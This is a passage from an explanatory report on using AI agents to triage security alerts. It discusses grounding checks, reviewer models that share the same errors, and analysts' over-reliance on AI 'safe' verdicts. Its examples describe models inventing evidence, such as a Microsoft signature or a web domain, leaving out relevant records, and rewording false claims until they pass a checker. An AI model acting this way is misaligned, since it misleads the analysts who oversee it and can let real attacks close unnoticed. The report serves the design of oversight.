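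Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The problem also extends beyond ordinary language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of judging model.

Two models can also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading text. In an example from Hu, Ahir and colleagues, a program used memory after releasing it. An outdated comment suggested that an earlier line had released the memory. The first model correctly reported a flaw but blamed the wrong line. The reviewing model read the same comment and accepted the explanation.

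In the ALERT-BENCH results, all five original approaches dismissed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, so their agreement did not guarantee that a dismissal was correct. Given how many attacks each approach missed, all five would have missed no more than about 17 of the same attacks if their errors had been independent. They all used GPT-4.1, so some overlap is unsurprising.

Agreement was still useful. All five approaches agreed in dismissing 905 alerts, of which 26 (2.9%) were attacks, compared with about 8% of the alerts that Direct-Prompt dismissed by itself. A SOC could reasonably send an alert to an analyst when the approaches disagree, but treating agreement as proof that an alert is harmless would have closed those 26 attack alerts.

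Adding reviewers has limits for the same reason. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that contradictions can reveal that models are wrong, but a self-consistent shared error produces no contradiction. Searching the finance workstations' history is more useful than getting a fourth opinion on R1 because it brings in new evidence.

### Selective citation

A justification can mislead even if every claim passes review. Suppose the model had written this about FIN-07:

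- Word started PowerShell at 09:14:02 (R1).
- The threat-intelligence service has no record of the file (R4).
- A search from 09:00 to 09:10 found no new scheduled tasks (R5).

Each of the three sentences is accurate, and its record supports it, but the justification for the benign verdict omits the allowed connection (R2) and the new library (R3). A reviewer that sees one claim and one record at a time would pass all three sentences. Hiding the rest of the case prevents the investigator's argument from influencing the reviewer, but it also stops the reviewer from detecting the omissions.

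The model may simply have kept the justification short, but the effect on the analyst is the same.

To find omissions, a checker has to start from the stored results instead of the justification:

1. Software lists every retrieved record that the justification doesn't cite.
2. It keeps those that involve the same host, account or file within, say, ten minutes of the alert, and groups repeated events.
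3. The model must explain why each remaining record or group leaves the verdict unchanged.
4. A challenger or an analyst reads these explanations beside the records.

For FIN-07, the list would contain R2 and R3. The model might still dismiss them for poor reasons, but it could no longer omit them unnoticed.

Code can make the list more reliably than some models. In the tests with inserted errors, GPT-4.1 detected at most 44% of the missing steps, although Mistral detected nearly all of them. People must still decide which records are relevant for the code to include, and a ten-minute window would miss a suspicious login from the day before.

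A justification can quote the logs accurately and still be false, because some log fields contain text chosen by an attacker. The justification should therefore attribute such text to the field it came from. For example, if a file's description field reads "Microsoft update", the justification can report that, but it needs separate evidence, such as a valid signature, to claim that the file is a Microsoft update.

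## What analysts see and what happens when a check fails

Three claims about FIN-07 fail the grounding check: the blocked connection, the clean file and the Microsoft signature. The software can delete the false claims, have the model rewrite them, mark them before showing them to an analyst, withhold the verdict, or send the alert to a person.

### Deleting and rewriting claims

Deleting the claims that failed the grounding check would leave FIN-07 with two grounds for a benign verdict: Word starting PowerShell is normal for finance staff, and nothing installed itself to survive a restart. Both are unsound, but both passed the check, so an analyst would see a short, tidy case. If a reviewer model then rejected both, the verdict would have no basis, but the alert could still close. Software that deletes claims therefore needs to recheck whether the remaining evidence supports the verdict.

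Deleting a false claim also hides a warning from the analyst. An analyst who knew that the model had invented a signature would rightly trust the rest of its work less, because false claims probably cluster in investigations where the searches went badly.

Rewriting works well for slips such as a wrong label or a miscopied hash, but the model may change the wording and keep the argument. If it is told that "blocked" is wrong, it might write that FIN-07 "made a routine connection". The software can't compare that phrase with any field, so the new sentence passes even though the logs support it no better than the old one.

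Repeated attempts make an unsupported claim more likely to pass the check. The stricter word-matching rule that Hu, Hu and colleagues tested accepted 7% of unsupported claims. If each new version of a claim were an independent attempt, 30% would get through within five versions and 52% within ten. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that learns why each version failed might correct the claim or might find wording that passes sooner.

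No experiment seems to have compared deletion with rewriting in triage. The nearest evidence on rewriting comes from Tsegai and colleagues, whose agents often made their verdicts worse when they reviewed them with their earlier reasoning still visible. A cautious design would allow one rewrite, let the model withdraw the claim or run a new search, and then have it reach the verdict afresh. It would also save every failed version.

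### Marking, withholding and sending to a person

Showing the false claim with a mark lets the analyst see "blocked" beside a record with the value "allowed" and judge how much the error matters. But this works only if somebody reads the justification, and nobody has to when an agent closes its own false positives.

Marks can also disappear when an analyst copies the text into a ticket. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examined 108 tickets that six analysts in a university SOC had worked on with an AI agent. On 26 of them, the analyst deleted the agent's stated uncertainty before filing the report. The analysts may often have been right to do so, because many of the uncertain verdicts concerned a kind of web tunnel that students commonly set up, which the analysts knew and the agent did not. But a warning about a failed check could be deleted in the same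 way, so the SOC should store check results separately from text that analysts can edit.

When the system withholds the verdict, the analyst sees the records and the check results but not the word "benign". This stops the analyst from relying on a conclusion whose evidence failed the check. The review takes longer, because the analyst has to do most of the reasoning that the agent was supposed to do.

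Sending the alert to a person is the safest response for a single alert, if that person reviews it. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey that found 55% of security alerts were never investigated or validated. Dropzone AI, which ran the survey, sells an agent that investigates alerts and so has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would mean that nobody investigates some of the alerts sent to a person.

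The right response depends on the fault. If a label is wrong, the AI should get one chance to rewrite the justification. If the AI searched the wrong ten minutes, it should search again. If it invented a record, which is more serious, the software should withhold the verdict and put the alert near the front of an analyst's queue.

### The cost of false failures

A checker also fails some sound claims, perhaps because of a time zone mismatch or unfamiliar wording. Suppose a SOC handles 1,000 alerts a day, each justification makes ten claims, and the checker wrongly fails 1% of sound claims independently. The chance that a fully sound justification gets at least one false failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If all 1,000 justifications are sound, the checker flags about 96 a day.

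The table shows how quickly the work grows if an analyst spends ten minutes on each flagged alert.

| Sound claims wrongly failed | Sound justifications flagged per day | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.7 hours |
| 1% | 96 | 16 hours |
| 5% | 401 | 67 hours |

At a 1% false-failure rate, handling the false failures would take two analysts a full working day. If ten of the 1,000 justifications contained a real error and the checker caught all ten, only about one flag in ten would be genuine, so analysts would have good reason to skim the flags.

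Most of this analyst time is spent reopening the whole alert. At a 1% false-failure rate, the checker wrongly fails about 100 of the day's 10,000 claims. If an analyst can settle each one in a minute by comparing the claim with its record, the work takes less than two hours.

Many false failures may also share one cause. For example, a wrong time-zone setting could cause every claim about the time of a firewall event to fail the check, and correcting the setting would prevent all of these failures. The checker should record why each claim failed so that staff can find such patterns.

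### Whether closing an alert needs stricter checks

The case for stricter checks on closure starts from the unequal costs. Let q be the chance that an alert is a real attack, given the evidence, r the cost of having a person review it, and L the average loss from wrongly closing an attack. If a review would always catch the attack, closing without one makes sense only when:

q < r / L

If a review costs £10 and a wrong closure costs £50,000 on average, the agent should close the alert only if the chance of an attack is below one in 5,000, and a few plausible sentences from the agent can't establish that the chance is that low.

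Models also close too many alerts about real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes tests in which a model reviewed every alert from a detection system over two-day runs. The model cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts where the events it read included part of an attack. This left no open alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected.

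Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. A majority thought that models should lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people.

The main argument against stricter closure is volume. If 900 of 1,000 alerts are harmless, a strict rule for closure applies to all 900 and can wrongly block any of them from being closed. Harmless explanations are also hard to document. The analysts knew that students often set up web tunnels, but this wasn't recorded in any log the agent could search.

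Wrong escalations also do harm, and how much depends on the action that follows. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that blocking a legitimate partner's domain or isolating a critical server disrupts the business. An analyst in the same study was less worried, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

False evidence can support escalating an alert as easily as closing it. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* found that models flag many harmless events as attacks. In one of the university tickets, a Windows machine had contacted a harmless service that reports a computer's public IP address. The alert linked to a known malware sample as background reading, and the agent reported the sample as though it were on the machine, even though it also stated that it had found no matching process there.

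Checks that log records exist and are quoted accurately should therefore be equally strict whether the AI escalates an alert or dismisses it. Code can run these checks in a fraction of a second, and an invented record is just as bad in a warning as in a dismissal. Dismissals should face stricter tests of whether the evidence is complete and supports the verdict, which is where AIDA applies its higher standard for them. Cutting off a server also needs strong evidence, whatever the rule for passing an alert to a colleague.

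### What analysts do with a wrong "safe" verdict

Sending a doubtful alert to an analyst helps only if the analyst doesn't simply accept the model's verdict. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this for Microsoft with 167 professional analysts. Each analyst classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

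- 52 worked without AI and saw the emails in random order.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open a brief explanation of each. Emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- 59 got the emails in that same order, but saw no verdicts or explanations and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had classified every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors. For each wrong "not malicious" verdict, Bono paired a malicious email with an explanation written for a similar harmless one. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, got the explanation for a real one. Each queue contained one such malicious email and one harmless email wrongly labeled "malicious". Bono also told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct.

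| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' result | With verdicts | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, wrongly called not malicious | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly called not malicious | Cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Attack, correctly called malicious | Caught it | 88% | 82% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 2.7 times as often as analysts without AI. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no statistically significant effect. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade article, claims that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had told them "safe". The trial is probably the source of that claim.

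Bono concludes that analysts add little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, and that the agent should close those emails by itself, as Microsoft's product does. But the same figures strongly support withholding the verdict when its evidence has failed a check. Of the attacks the agent wrongly clears, automatic closure catches none, analysts who see the verdict catch 54%, and analysts without AI catch 83%. The case for withholding every verdict is weaker, because analysts without AI also called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, while analysts who saw correct verdicts called 14% of them malicious.

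The order of the emails may explain part of the difference. Analysts with verdicts saw the planted attack late in the queue, among harmless emails, while the others could see it at any point. Results from the group with sorted emails but no verdicts could separate the effect of order from that of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report how many of these attacks that group missed. The planted explanations also described emails in general terms and cited no log records, so the trial tested wrong verdicts with plausible explanations, but not false citations.

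Better average performance can hide this problem. Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) found that analysts using Dropzone's agent worked 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. Bono's analysts also did better on harmless emails when the agent was right. Neither average measures how often people catch the agent's mistakes.

People can trust AI too little as well as too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. These figures depend partly on how often the AI was right, since people can reject correct advice only when they get it.

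In interviews with Thurner and colleagues, staff rated over-reliance the most serious of the five risks they were asked about. A few admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output, and blamed time pressure, tiredness and habit. One manager described how people skip a review because the tool has worked well so far, and then skip it "again and again". These are opinions rather than measurements, but they describe a gradual change that a trial with 25 emails can't capture.

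### Do citations make people check?

A citation can prompt a reader to check a claim, or it can make the claim look already checked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent to a reader) from its utility (whether it helps the reader reach a goal, such as a better decision). A label like R9 can make an explanation more plausible without adding any utility.

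Liu and Gao summarise earlier experiments suggesting that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

The university study shows how much ease of checking matters to working analysts. At first, the agent reported its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts wouldn't rely on it, and one repeated every lookup by hand. The researchers then changed the software to save a screenshot of the source's own page with each lookup, which a text-only model could not fabricate as it could a written report.

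Analysts used the agent on about 1% of tickets in the first four weeks and 48% in the last four. After screenshots were introduced, analysts kept at least some of them in 90% of the reports. The size of the effect is uncertain because other things also changed, including the prompts and the model, and only three tickets came before the screenshots.

Higher use doesn't show that analysts read the screenshots critically. They sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets and asked for raw evidence on six. Judging by the study's counts, they accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts but downgraded eight of its 30 malicious ones. Nobody independently reinvestigated the benign tickets, so those verdicts may all have been correct, but the pattern resembles Bono's.

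In one ticket, the agent named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any tool result. The domain fitted the pattern that had triggered the alert, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst caught it only by asking where it had come from. This was the only fabrication the researchers recorded in 108 tickets, but they were studying how analysts used the drafts and did not audit every claim, so the figure is not an error rate.

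A direct test would show analysts the same wrong verdict with no citation, with a label, and with the raw record, then count how many opened the record and how many accepted the verdict. There seems to be no such test with security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how such signals affect analysts' decisions, particularly where one kind of error does more harm than the other.

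### Elastic's operations centre

*Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* describes the SOC at Elastic, which sells security software. Its agents initially reached the right verdict about 60% of the time, and analysts stopped reading their long summaries. Elastic then gave the agents more context, including instructions for each detection rule, details about the user's job, and analysts' reasons for closing similar cases in the past 30 days. Accuracy rose to 92% without a change of model.

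"Accuracy" here means agreement between the agent's verdict and the reason an analyst chose when closing the case. Elastic doesn't describe any audit of the cited evidence. An agent could invent a signature, call the alert benign and count as correct if the analyst also closed it as benign.

The measure also becomes less independent as analysts come to trust the agent, because they can see its verdict before they choose a reason for closing the case. Elastic added a "Close Case: AI Correct" button to its chat system that assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closing notes and closes it. If an analyst clicks the button without checking, the case still looks like a success. The agents treat past closures as "the truth", so a careless closure can become evidence in later cases.

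The improvement may still be real. The extra context is what an agent needs to tell ordinary activity from an attack, and analysts who had ignored the summaries began to use them. But the 92% could reflect better verdicts, analysts agreeing more readily, or both. Elastic could find out by having analysts investigate a random sample of closed cases without seeing the AI's verdict, and by comparing the evidence in those cases with the logs.

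The summaries both help and hinder checking. They link to the agent's queries, and when a search for related alerts finds nothing, the agent has to state the time window it searched. But the prompt also asks for an opening summary for "an analyst who has 5 seconds", with "no hedging". That instruction could remove words such as "probably" that would make a reader look further.

### A display that makes checking quick

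A good display lets an analyst test a claim without leaving the page. For FIN-07, it might look like this:

| The model's claim | Kind | Stored evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 shows a blocked connection | Observation | 09:14:05, FIN-07 to 203.0.113.45, action "allowed" | Mismatch |
| The file is known to be clean | Observation | Lookup of the file's hash: "no record" | Mismatch |
| update.dll carries a Microsoft signature | Observation | No R9 | Not found |
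| Nothing installed itself to survive a restart | Inference | New scheduled tasks, 09:00 to 09:10: zero rows. Alert event: 09:14 | Window ends before the event |
| Word starting PowerShell is normal for finance staff | Inference | One event on FIN-07 at 09:14:02. No search of other machines | Unchecked |

The software should fill the evidence column from stored results, because a record retyped by the model would itself need checking. It should show the result the model received when it searched, rather than a link that reruns the query, which may return different rows and takes longer to read. When a search found nothing, the software should show the query and its time range next to the time of the alert, so that an analyst can quickly see the four-minute gap on FIN-07.

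The model shouldn't decide alone what counts as an observation, since it may present an inference as a fact. A simple rule is to label a sentence an observation only if it reports the value of a stored field or the result of a lookup, and to label everything else an inference. The sentence about finance staff would then be labeled an inference, however confidently the model worded it.

The display should also show what the investigation didn't establish. Antipov argues that a good AI investigator should hand over the sequence of events, the original records and an honest list of what it could not find out. For FIN-07, that list would include the command that PowerShell ran, the file's signature and any scheduled tasks created after 09:14.

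The display should show the verdict last, or only after the analyst has recorded a first opinion. That would be too slow for every alert, but it suits alerts with a failed check and a random sample of the others. A SOC can test whether its display works by occasionally planting a justification with a known false claim and counting how many analysts notice. Most of the planted cases should have benign verdicts, because analysts in both Bono's trial and the university SOC were least inclined to question those.
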